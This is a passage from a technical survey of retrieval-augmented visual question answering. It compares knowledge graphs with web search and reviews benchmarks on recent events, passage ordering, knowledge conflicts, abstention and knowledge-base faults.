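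| VISPATH with GPT-4o | 74.0 | 62.4 | 57.0 |

VISPATH's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 8.6 points at two steps to 4.3 at four. PoG used GPT-4o and had the right starting point, but it did worse than GPT-4o alone at every number of steps. Each extra step is another chance to follow the wrong relation, so a long search can be less reliable than the model's own memory.

These scores probably include some wrong answers of the right general kind, because an answer passed if a program rated its similarity to the reference at 0.3 or more, where identical text scores 1. VISPATH's search also stops after three steps, so on four-step questions marked correct, the model must have supplied the last step from memory or given an answer similar enough to pass.

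Finding the starting entity was again a weak point. On ReasonVQA, another dataset of this type, the vision model's first choice matched the right Wikidata entry only 24.1% of the time. VISPATH checks whether each candidate has a relation that fits the question. This check, which would help with the Aleppo pine, raised the figure to 42.7%. On VISPATH's own test questions, removing the check lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 56.2%, more than removing any other part. VISPATH scored 68.0% on ReasonVQA, so it got credit for at least a quarter of the questions without finding the exact starting entity. In some of those cases, it may have started from a near-duplicate of the right entry. In the rest, it got credit through memory, luck or lenient scoring.

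*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains, averaging 3.5 steps across text and images. GPT-4o answered 24.3% of the questions exactly right from memory and 66.1% when it received all the correct texts and images. With mKG-RAG it scored about 19%. mKG-RAG was at a disadvantage because the questions contain no photographs, so it had to run without its usual retriever. Its image search still found 38.1% of the necessary images among its first five results, but when a question needed several pieces of evidence, finding only some of them often led to worse answers than finding none.

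## Tests on events after a model's training data end

A model can't have learned about events after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, so lookup should help most with those events. On *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, GPT-4o's accuracy was 70.07% on claims from before 2024 and 48.74% on the newest ones. The newer claims may also be harder in other ways, but the 21-point drop suggests that GPT-4o lacked information that lookup could supply.

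### Building a test the model cannot have seen

One way to build such a test is to take pictures and questions from recent news. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2025) did this for LiveVQA in *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge*. LiveVQA has 107,143 questions about 28,488 images. The material dates from April 2024 to early May 2025 and comes from YouTube videos, academic papers and news sites such as CNN and the BBC. Half of the 3,000 test questions ask what an image shows, such as a place, person or event, and the other half ask for a further fact about it. The researchers kept only questions that a person with a web browser could answer within ten minutes, and dropped those that two of four leading models could already answer.

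These dates don't guarantee that the material is new to a model. LiveVQA starts in April 2024, but GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's is January 2025, so Gemini's training data may cover most of the period. Dropping the questions that models could answer helps, but by design it also lowers the models' scores without lookup, which makes the gain from lookup look larger.

Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, avoided the overlap by testing models on facts that appeared after the models' release. They collected 4,928 news items and 4,494 entities that had appeared since 2024, finding the entities by comparing copies of Wikipedia from different dates. They tested two models released in 2023. One, LLaVA-1.5, answered 4.89% of the questions correctly without help.

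Other tests cover facts that change. *MINED* (2025) stores the successive values of a property, such as the clubs Lionel Messi has played for, and tests models on the current value or the value in a given period. Questions about the current value remain usable as long as somebody keeps their reference answers up to date.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), a text-only study, has the strictest design. It uses 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest cutoff reported for any model tested. It also excludes changes announced before 1 February, which a model could have read about in advance. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna still answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly, so a model can infer or guess some new facts.

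A test with fixed dates eventually becomes outdated as newer models are trained on later data. MMSearch has 300 questions, 171 of them with an image, and its news questions cover May to August 2024. *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning* (2026) still used it more than two years later. For a model trained in 2026, most of those news events probably happened before its training data end.

### Dyn-VQA and repeated search

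In *Benchmarking Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation with Dynamic VQA Dataset*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) sorted the 1,452 English and Chinese questions in their dataset, Dyn-VQA, by how often the answers change. Answers change fast (within about a year) for 385 questions, slowly for 494 and never for 573. Annotators first wrote the questions in text, where possible about things that had emerged in the previous six months. They then replaced names with phrases such as "this player" and added a picture from Google, avoiding Wikipedia and other sources common in training data.

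The researchers compared several fixed lookup methods with OmniSearch, an agent that plans its searches as it goes. If the question is about the latest film of an actor in a picture, OmniSearch might first search with the picture to identify him as Cillian Murphy, then search for his films, then search again to find the most recent. At each step, a planning model writes a sub-question and selects a web search, an image search using words, or an image search using the picture. A second model answers the sub-question from the results, and the planning model then either continues or stops.

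The table gives GPT-4V's scores from mid-2024, based on how many words each answer shares with the reference answer. For the ideal-query row, the researchers supplied a search query that left only the last step to look up.

| Lookup | Fast-changing | Slow-changing | Never changing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63 | 27.80 | 40.82 | 30.25 |
| One image search | 20.18 | 33.21 | 50.00 | 35.87 |
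| One web search with the question | 22.48 | 30.92 | 40.84 | 32.59 |
| Caption of the image, then one web search | 24.90 | 36.74 | 45.76 | 37.15 |
| OmniSearch | 44.04 | 49.58 | 54.45 | 50.03 |
| Ideal query supplied | 45.59 | 54.23 | 60.78 | 54.52 |
| People | 51.63 | 60.02 | 53.19 | 55.12 |

An image search added 9 points on questions whose answers never change but fewer than 3 on questions whose answers change quickly. This is probably because identifying the thing in the picture is enough if the model already knows the fact, but if the fact has changed, the model also has to find the new value.

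Without lookup, GPT-4V scored 23 points lower on questions whose answers change quickly than on questions whose answers don't change. Using a caption and one web search reduced this gap only to 21 points, while OmniSearch, which searches repeatedly, reduced it to 10. OmniSearch also cost more, at about 4.5 cents per question compared with 1.9 cents for the single search.

Using a stronger model for planning raised the score more than using it to answer the sub-questions. With the small model Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles, the system scored about 40%. Using GPT-4V only to answer the sub-questions raised this to 43%, and using it only as the planner raised it to 46%.

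### Recent news and newer models

Later studies tested newer models, but not the leading models of late 2026. *MMSearch-R1* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested models with a fixed sequence of two searches. The model first receives the titles and thumbnails of five web pages with matching images. It then writes a text query, reads summaries of five more pages, and answers. *ToolSmith* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead let models use search and image tools for up to 15 rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent on MMSearch and LiveVQA.

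| Model | Kind of lookup | MMSearch: alone | MMSearch: with lookup | LiveVQA: alone | LiveVQA: with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Two fixed searches | 22.2 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two fixed searches | 26.9 | 62.5 | 27.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Two fixed searches | 12.8 | 52.2 | 17.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Up to 15 rounds | 20.5 | 62.6 | 32.7 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | Up to 15 rounds | 36.8 | 56.1 | 42.3 | 50.7 |

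Lookup helped every model. GPT-4o gained 40 points on MMSearch and 33 on LiveVQA, about twice its gains on the older kinds of question in InfoSeek (16 points) and SimpleVQA (17 points). This supports the claim that lookup is most useful for recent events, although LiveVQA's removal of easy questions may account for part of the difference.

GPT-5 gained the least, for at least two possible reasons. It refused to identify some people in photographs, which lowered its scores. It also started from a higher score, perhaps because its training data covered more of the events. The two studies may have used different selections from LiveVQA, so small differences between their rows mean little.

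Whether search improves accuracy depends on the kind of search. On LiveVQA's news questions, Fu and colleagues found that text search slightly reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy, from 27.0% to 25.0% on questions about what an image shows and from 5.2% to 3.6% on questions about further facts. A search tool that also accepts images raised these figures to 42.0% and 27.2%. Text search is of little use for a question about "this building" until the model or a tool has identified the building.

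This dependence on recognition may explain why text-only results are so much better. The open questions of Walters and colleagues name the person or company concerned, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 91.8% on them when it could search a fixed set of results. That score excludes cases in which it declined to answer. None of the models above got close to 90% on news pictures, though the tests differ in other ways too.

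### Learning when to search

Two fixed searches waste effort when a model already knows the answer. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, MMSearch-R1-7B, to decide for itself whether to search, up to a maximum of two searches. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and adjusts its weights towards those that earn a higher reward:

reward = 0.9 × a × p + 0.1 × f

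Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 if the response follows the required format. The factor p reduces the credit for a correct answer if the model searched, so the reward is higher when the model answers correctly from memory. About 3,400 of the 5,000 training questions required a search.

MMSearch-R1-7B scored 53.8% on MMSearch and 48.4% on LiveVQA, slightly more than the model it was trained from, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored with two fixed searches. It used 88.5% of the permitted searches on MMSearch and 76.2% on LiveVQA, but only 42.5% on SimpleVQA, which has less recent material. Training therefore taught the model something about the limits of its knowledge, which models' stated confidence conveys poorly.

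Given the small gain in accuracy, some of OmniSearch's large lead probably came from better queries, which a system can write without searching many times. In the fixed method of Wu and colleagues, the model sees the image results before it writes its text query, whereas the comparable methods in Dyn-VQA attach a caption to the question.

### Looking up new facts or retraining on them

Instead of looking information up, a model can be trained further on new material. Jiang and colleagues tried both methods with the same collection of news and entities. Retraining all of LLaVA-1.5's weights raised its accuracy from 4.89% to 18.02%, while retrieval using both the picture and the text raised it to 40.68%. Retraining also damaged other abilities, especially following instructions. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on LiveVQA, scores rose by 4.2 points on one general test but fell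 from 65.80% to 58.16% on another, which measures visual perception.

The better search method depended on the type of question. On questions about new entities, LLaVA-1.5 reached 31.80% accuracy with image retrieval and 9.50% with text retrieval. On news questions, text retrieval did better, with 37.32% accuracy against 19.28% for image retrieval, presumably because these questions often describe the event in words.

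Even when given the correct passage, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 56.13% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 answered 75.02% correctly with the passage but 39.61% when it had to search the web itself, so failing to find the right material accounted for more than half of its errors when searching. The remaining 25 points include some correct answers that were marked wrong because they did not contain the exact reference answer.

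### CRAG-MM: a knowledge graph and the web

None of the tests so far separates a structured source from web pages. *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for smart glasses, comes closer. It has 6,462 single questions and 1,956 longer conversations, and 79% of its 7,943 images show the wearer's view. Some images are deliberately dark, blurred or partly blocked. The questions include what a sofa costs on Amazon and whether a hairdryer would work in Europe.

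The benchmark provides a knowledge graph indexed by 68,000 images of 26,000 entities and a text search over 800,000 web pages. Searching the graph with a photograph returns similar pictures and the stored attributes of the things in them, such as a skyscraper's architect and number of floors.

A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining to answer earns 0. The final score is therefore the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a model has probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is

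p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Answering pays only when p is above one half. The table shows percentages for three of the nine models tested on single questions.

| Model | Sources | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Graph | 39.3 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Graph and web | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | None | 28.2 | 39.1 | 32.8 | −4.6 |
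| Llama 3.2 90B | Graph | 13.5 | 71.0 | 15.6 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Graph and web | 30.1 | 50.1 | 19.8 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 30.9 | 28.9 | 40.2 | −9.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Graph | 24.5 | 21.5 | 54.0 | −29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Graph and web | 30.7 | 0.9 | 68.4 | −37.7 |

The graph raised the scores of eight of the nine models, but five of those eight gave fewer correct answers with it. Their scores improved because they declined to answer more often and so made fewer mistakes. Adding the web increased the number of correct answers for every model.

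Much of the graph's weakness lies in linking photographs to the right entities. The graph contains 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole photograph finds the right one only 52% of the time. Cropping the photograph by hand raises this to 58%.

The comparison between triples and web pages is still not fair, because the second version uses both. It writes its web query using names found in the graph, so some of the gain credited to the web depends on the graph. It also gives the model up to 8,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, compared with 2,000 from the graph. Wang and colleagues did not test the web alone or report results by the date of the facts.

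They also tested GPT-5 with its own live web search in September 2025. It answered 62.7% of the questions correctly and 30.5% wrongly, for a score of 32.2. This is almost the same score as GPT-5 Mini with the supplied sources, because GPT-5 gave many more correct answers but also many more wrong ones.

### How quickly knowledge bases take in new facts

A knowledge base can supply a new fact only after a series of delays:

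total delay = time to record + time to publish + time to load

A system can use a new fact from a knowledge base only after somebody records it, the operators publish the updated data, and the system's builders load the data. If the system queries Wikidata directly, most of the delay is the wait for an editor. That wait is probably short for a new head of government and much longer for a small museum's new director.

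None of the studies described here measured that wait, but *Retrieved but Not Read* offers indirect evidence. Walters and colleagues took many of their facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The changes happened after mid-February 2026, and one of the published tests is dated 8 August, so volunteers had recorded some of them within six months. The researchers could extract only changes that someone had already entered, so their data can't show how many were missing.

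DBpedia's programs can extract a change only after it has reached Wikipedia. A system that runs on the June 2021 snapshot has no facts from later years, even if Wikipedia has them. Because ConceptNet's commonsense facts rarely change, slow updates do little harm, but ConceptNet is also of little use for news.

Researchers often use a saved copy of a knowledge base so that others can repeat their experiments. The text benchmark *TIME* (May 2025) uses a copy of Wikidata from 1 November 2024. The 2026 benchmark of Cai and colleagues uses Wikipedia articles saved in August 2025. ImageGraph, whose facts come from Freebase, still works as a dataset, but it can no longer get updates from Freebase, which has closed.

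### Triples compared with web pages

No study described here isolates the effect of triples on answers about events after a model's training data end. That would require giving one model the same questions about recent events twice, once with current triples and once with web pages. Most of the evidence that lookup helps with recent events comes from web search. It applies to knowledge bases only if they contain the new facts and the system can find them.

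New facts usually appear on the web before they reach a knowledge base, because its editors need a source. The web also covers details that a general knowledge base is unlikely to track, such as today's price for a sofa.

Triples can be more precise. The fixed searches in Dyn-VQA struggled with "What is his latest film?" because they returned several films without making their order clear. A knowledge base can sort them by date. With simplified names, the SPARQL query is:

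```
SELECT ?film WHERE {
  ?film :castMember      :CillianMurphy .
  ?film :publicationDate ?date .
}
ORDER BY DESC(?date) LIMIT 1
```

The first two lines inside the braces find the actor's films and their dates. The last line sorts the films from newest to oldest and keeps only the first. If nobody has entered the newest film, the query returns the one before it, with no sign that anything is missing. It may also return an unreleased film if an editor has entered a future release date.

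Triples also let a reader trace the facts behind an answer, an advantage that Wu and colleagues claim for VISPATH. A web citation can make an outdated answer look well supported. In one test, Walters and colleagues told Luna that the date was 8 August 2026 and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results, and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

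Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of its live searches. Across the models tested on saved search results, the cited page contradicted the answer in 6.4% of cases when the model had opened no pages, and in 2.3% when it had opened the page it cited. A triple is short enough to fit whole in the model's input, so the model doesn't need to open a page to read it. But a triple can be just as out of date as the PayPal article, and a reader can check it only if an editor has added a date or a reference.

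Some recent agents combine the two sources. Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 write new search tools for other models to use. Many of the useful ones ran an image search and then looked up the result in a structured knowledge base. One question showed a picture of a man and asked when "he" gave $50 million to create the Hastings Initiative. An agent without these tools searched before identifying the man and credited the gift to Eric Schmidt. With the tools, it identified Reed Hastings first and found the right year with one web search. The tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on LiveVQA from 50.7% to 56.7%, though the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the knowledge base.

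## Experiments with wrong, missing and conflicting facts

Retrieval can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In the example in section 2, a passage about a presidential library led GPT-3.5 to name the wrong university. An overall score hides such cases because it reflects only the difference between the number of answers retrieval corrected and the number it made wrong. Some researchers have counted these cases separately, and others have deliberately given models wrong, incomplete or contradictory material.

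### Rescued and spoiled answers

Lin and Byrne (2022), in *Retrieval Augmented Visual Question Answering with Outside Knowledge*, proposed two measures for RAVQA, one of the systems in section 5. On OK-VQA, RAVQA retrieves documents from a collection of 168,306 gathered through Google Search. Lin and Byrne compared its answers with those its language model, T5, gave without documents. The hit success ratio (HSR) is the share of questions answered correctly only with retrieval. The free success rate (FSR) is the share answered correctly both with and without it. An answer counts as correct here if at least one annotator gave it.

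| Version | HSR (%) | FSR (%) | All correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier joint training method, 5 documents | 12.28 | 40.24 | 52.52 |
| Retriever kept fixed, 5 documents | 15.01 | 40.76 | 55.77 |
| RAVQA, 5 documents | 16.75 | 41.97 | 58.72 |
| RAVQA, 50 documents | 17.32 | 42.09 | 59.41 |

Neither measure counts the spoiled answers, but simple arithmetic gives an estimate:

accuracy with retrieval = HSR + FSR

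accuracy without retrieval = FSR + spoiled

Without documents, T5 scored 46.16% under the softer VQA rule. For the versions in the table, the share of correct answers is about 9% higher than the VQA score, which suggests that T5 alone got about 50% right. Subtracting the FSR of 42% leaves about 8% of questions that T5 got right alone but wrong with five documents, while retrieval corrected about 17%. The documents may not have caused all of the new errors, since any two versions of a network disagree on some questions. Still, a system that ignored its documents whenever they would have made a right answer wrong could have answered about 67% of questions correctly instead of 59%.

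Retrievers return bad documents partly because of how they are trained. Few datasets mark which passage supports an answer, so researchers often treat any passage containing the answer word as a good one. In *Entity-Focused Dense Passage Retrieval for Outside-Knowledge Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2022) show two passages that contain the correct answer, "vegetable", although only the one about bell peppers is relevant. Their system identifies the important things in the question and image, such as a teddy bear, and re-ranks 80 passages by how well they match. This raised the share of the top five passages that contain the answer only from 33.3% to 34.4%, but the measure also counts irrelevant passages, so it may miss part of the improvement. Similarly, one version of Lin and Byrne's system retrieved a document containing the answer less often than the version with a fixed retriever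 (77.67% against 81.25%) but had a higher VQA score (52.98% against 51.22%).

### Deciding when to use what was retrieved

A direct remedy is to predict whether retrieved material will help. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that makes this prediction from image features and the model's internal processing of the text. The system uses pictures from a Google image search only if the prediction is positive. This was more accurate than always using the pictures on InfoSeek, OK-VQA and Encyclopedic-VQA, though the size of the improvement varied.

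*WikiSeeker* (2026) instead has a vision-language model check whether the retrieved text is sufficient. If it is, a language model answers from the text. If not, the vision-language model answers from what it learned in training. This division is sensible because, in section 7, PaLM seldom answered correctly when given the wrong article.

Neither method can correct a mistake made after a successful retrieval. *Learning to Search* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between searching and answering directly. In one of its failures, the retrieved text contained the correct value, but the model misunderstood the question and picked a different attribute.

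### The right passage among wrong ones

Most systems give the model several passages in case the first is wrong. *Lost at the End* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the order matters. For each question, the researchers gave small open models one right passage and nine wrong ones. The wrong passages were among a strong retriever's top 50, so they were usually on similar subjects. The researchers changed only the position of the right passage. The table gives accuracy in per cent on about 500 questions from each dataset.

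| Model | InfoSeek: right passage first | InfoSeek: last | Encyclopedic-VQA: first | Encyclopedic-VQA: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 28.6 | 63.2 | 36.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 40.1 | 22.2 | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6 | 35.5 | 65.6 | 47.4 |

Accuracy was 16 to 26 points lower when the right passage came last. It was not much better when the passage came in the middle, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B scoring 32.3% on InfoSeek. Even when the models received only the right passage, they scored just 50% to 72%.

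The position of the right passage also affected the type of error. When it came first, 30.1% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on InfoSeek were answers that appeared in a wrong passage but not in the right one, compared with 56.5% when the right passage came last. When asked who operates Dresden's main railway station, the model named the operator of the Munich underground, an answer it took from the first passage.

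The first passage in such a list is normally also the most similar to the question, so either its position or its content might mislead the model. Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the wrong passages to separate these explanations. The model then took 73 wrong answers from the least similar passage, which was now first, and only 7 from the most similar one. Position mattered more than similarity. Removing the image did not reduce the effect, so it seems to come from how these models process text.

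An earlier study, *Who is in the Spotlight* (2025), found a somewhat different pattern. GPT-4o scored 50.8% on a text task with the key document first, 45.1% with it in the middle and 46.8% at the end. Accuracy recovered only slightly at the end, though the paper describes the curve as U-shaped. Both studies found the first position best. The much larger effect in *Lost at the End* may come from its harder distractors, although the models and questions also differed.

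Liu and colleagues tried several remedies without retraining the models:

- Choosing a more varied set of passages gained at most one point.
- Moving the right passage to the front raised accuracy from 47.64% to 50.79% on 254 questions where it was already among the first ten. This gain was too small to distinguish from chance.
- Reversing the order of the wrong passages made no clear difference on either dataset.
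- Using a larger model helped more. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 37.3% on InfoSeek with the right passage last, 8.7 points more than the 7B version, but this was still 10.5 points below its score with the right passage first.

They conclude that designers should work on the answering model instead of retrieval. The evidence for that is mixed, because the second test excluded every question whose right passage was outside the first ten, and better retrieval would help those questions most. The experiments do show that how often the right passage appears somewhere in the list is a poor guide to accuracy. When the list already had a correct passage at the front, adding a second at the end raised accuracy only from 50.8% to 53.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

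### Correct pictures help people more than models

Retrieved pictures can help when the photograph in the question shows something partly hidden or from an unusual angle. A car photographed from above is easier to identify with a front view for comparison. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,353 multiple-choice questions of this kind for *MRAG-Bench* and tested 14 models with no extra pictures, with pictures found by CLIP, and with correct pictures selected by people. The models usually received five pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent for people and some of the models.

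| | No extra pictures | Retrieved pictures | Correct pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.47 | 61.38 | 71.63 |
| GPT-4o | 68.68 | 68.96 | 74.50 |
| Gemini Pro | 61.71 | 65.93 | 71.40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.87 | 63.56 | 71.10 |
| Pixtral-12B | 47.97 | 45.97 | 59.28 |
| VILA1.5-13B | 43.68 | 35.48 | 47.01 |

Correct pictures raised people's accuracy by 33.16 points and GPT-4o's by 5.82. These gains exaggerate the difference because people started 30 points lower and had more room to improve. The share of errors removed, which was 54% for people and 19% for GPT-4o, is a fairer comparison. GPT-4o still had the higher final score.

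The models showed a clearer weakness with retrieved pictures. These pictures removed 37% of people's errors but less than 1% of GPT-4o's, and nine of the ten open models did worse with them than with no pictures. All ten improved when given correct pictures, so they could use relevant evidence but were misled by the wrong pictures. In one example, two of the five retrieved pictures were correct. Gemini Pro answered correctly, but an open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, followed the wrong pictures.

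Even a correct picture could lower accuracy on questions about objects with a missing part. One picture of the complete object raised people's accuracy from 58.82% to 83.33% but lowered GPT-4o's from 47.62% to 30.95%, perhaps because GPT-4o confused the two pictures.

These are 2024 models, and newer ones may compare pictures better. Correct evidence can also help far more when a model lacks the facts. On CrossModalQA, Cai and colleagues found that supplying the correct texts and images raised GPT-4o's accuracy by more than 40 points and helped much more than switching to a stronger answering model.

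### Retrieved facts that contradict the model's memory

To test whether models follow their memory or the retrieved text, researchers give them false statements about familiar things. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,573 items in *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*. Some items misname the thing pictured, for example by calling the Empire State Building the Eiffel Tower. Others name it correctly but change a fact, such as Elon Musk's year of birth. The table shows how often three models kept their original answer or adopted the false one when they answered in their own words. The remaining answers matched neither.

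| Model | Wrong name: kept (%) | Wrong name: adopted (%) | False fact: kept (%) | False fact: adopted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66 | 20 | 26 | 62 |
| InternVL3-8B | 60 | 19 | 27 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 2 | 36 | 47 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that vision-language models, unlike language models, rely on their memory more than on outside evidence. Their averages support this, but almost half of the items have a wrong name, so the picture contradicts the text and the model is right to keep its original answer. When the text changed a fact that couldn't be checked against the picture, all three models adopted the false version more often than they kept their own. On multiple-choice questions, the open models did each about equally often, while GPT-4o mini kept its own answer more often (54% against 43%).

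The contrast with language models is also too simple. *Task Matters* (2025) found that text-only models did worse too when the required answer contradicted their memory, except on tasks that needed no knowledge. They also followed less plausible passages less often.

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that how often models answer from memory depends on whether the question names a thing or shows it. They gave seven open models a false statement, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, followed by a question that either named the tower or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases where the model could identify the thing and recall the true fact. The table gives the percentage of answers from memory for five of the models.

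| Model | Artist of a work: named | Artist: shown | Country of a building: named | Country: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.6 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 83.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.0 | 52.2 | 21.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.5 | 24.5 | 35.2 | 55.5 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 37.4 | 84.7 | 91.1 | 98.3 |

Most models answered from memory more often when the question included a picture of its subject. The difference almost disappeared for years of birth, and Gemma-3-27B showed little difference on any relation, so no single figure describes how models handle conflicts.

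The model probably answers from memory more often when a thing is pictured than when it is named because it identifies pictured things later, a delay that Venhoff and colleagues found (see section 6). When the question names a thing, the model connects the name with the retrieved statement in its early layers, which weakens its usual recall of the fact. With a picture, this connection forms too late to weaken recall. When Paraselli and colleagues copied the picture's representation from a later layer into the first layer, the share of answers from memory fell close to the level for named things.

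In VQA, a correct update contradicts a model's memory just as a false statement does. A model that ignores retrieved facts about pictured things avoids some errors, but it also misses real changes, such as the sale of a painting to a museum in another country.

Asking three of the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. The gap between shown and named things grew slightly in two of them. It shrank by 11 points in the third, Gemma-3-12B, but mainly because that model began to answer from memory more often for named things too. Putting the question's picture next to the retrieved statement worked better, but the benefit was smaller with a different picture of the same thing, which is what a real knowledge base would nearly always have.

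Models can't be relied on to report a contradiction either. Jia and colleagues asked three models whether the supplied material conflicted with their internal knowledge. The models answered correctly 75% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected only 51% of the false facts about people and brands.

### Declining when the facts are missing

Sometimes no available evidence answers the question. *SegSub* (2025) creates such cases by editing a picture to remove the thing the question is about, so the only correct response is to say that information is missing. It also pairs pictures that contradict each other.

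*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 examples, some of which the researchers had made unanswerable. With ordinary instructions, the models rarely declined to answer, and even a simple rule based on the model's confidence worked better. The models did decline when an image or text was missing. When the evidence was poor or contradictory, which is more common after a bad search, they tried to reconcile it and answered anyway. Systems in which several models work together declined more appropriately but were somewhat less accurate.

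CRAG-MM, the smart-glasses benchmark in section 8, penalises wrong answers but not declining. *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (2025) reports these percentages for a Llama vision model on that benchmark:

| Version | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 25.00 | 15.38 | 59.62 | −34.62 |
| With retrieval | 27.88 | 9.62 | 62.50 | −34.62 |
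| With retrieval and checks on the answer | 14.42 | 82.70 | 2.88 | 11.54 |

Retrieval added as many wrong answers as right ones, because the model declined less often. The checks removed about 95% of the wrong answers but also about half of the right ones. With the checks, 83% of the answers given were right, compared with 31% for retrieval without checks. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 104 questions, so the 83% figure may be based on 18 answers.

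A system that declines four out of five questions is of limited use. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first 50 web results contain the necessary fact for 88.6% of CRAG-MM's questions, so few of the facts are missing. The checks mostly compensated for failures to find or use the available facts.

### Faults in knowledge bases

Triples are short, which avoids some of the problems with long passages, but a triple may contain too little information to be useful, as with ConceptNet's many RelatedTo facts. For MKG-RAG-Bench, the benchmark of triple retrieval in section 7, Wang and colleagues used a language model to remove triples that were too generic, such as (Sun, is_a, star). This improved the test questions, but it does not establish how many more questions a working system would answer correctly with a filtered graph.

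A precise relation can also have too many answers. In that benchmark's medical graph, the same relation often links a common entry such as "lung" to many others. A query about such an entry returns a long list, and the system has to guess which item the user means.

The researchers also tried re-ranking the retrieved triples, which helped on one of their two graphs and hurt on the other. The table compares re-ranking with a single search that used picture and text together, and covers only questions that include a picture. The last column gives the percentage of GPT-5's answers that exactly matched the reference.

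| Graph | Method | Correct triples found in first five (%) | GPT-5's exact matches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Single search | 4.25 | 3.88 |
| Medical | With re-ranking | 8.62 | 8.14 |
| General | Single search | 64.09 | 17.64 |
| General | With re-ranking | 33.77 | 11.11 |

Re-ranking doubled the share of correct triples on the medical graph, where many scans look alike, but nearly halved it on the general graph. Designers therefore need to test re-ranking on their own data before relying on it.

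Ambiguous names cause a different error, in which the system retrieves accurate facts about a namesake. This error may be one reason Wikidata helped less than ConceptNet in section 4. The best remedy so far is VISPATH's check that an entry has a relation that fits the question, which greatly improved Wikidata matching in section 7. The check can't distinguish between two entries of the same kind, such as two churches with the same name whose entries both include an architect.

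Coverage also varies by language. DBpedia extracts facts from each language edition of Wikipedia separately, so a shrine with an article only in Vietnamese will be missing from the English data. Wikidata combines languages in one entry, but a volunteer still has to create the entry and add a name in the user's language. None of the experiments described here measured accuracy by region or language, so we don't know how much this affects VQA. Adding web search could fill some gaps, and it helped on CRAG-MM, but the web also has more pages in some languages than in others.

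Finally, people can plant false entries in a knowledge base that anyone can edit. None of these studies tested this directly, but the conflict experiments suggest what would happen if a system retrieved such an entry. In the experiments by Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B adopted 62% of the false facts it received, InternVL3-8B adopted 53%, and GPT-4o mini adopted 47%. When the models received two conflicting false versions of the same fact, the rate rose to 76% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 72% for InternVL3-8B but stayed at 47% for GPT-4o mini.

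The usual precautions are to prefer statements with a reference and to compare several sources. Comparison helps only if the sources are independent. For example, a false value in a Wikipedia infobox can also appear in DBpedia.
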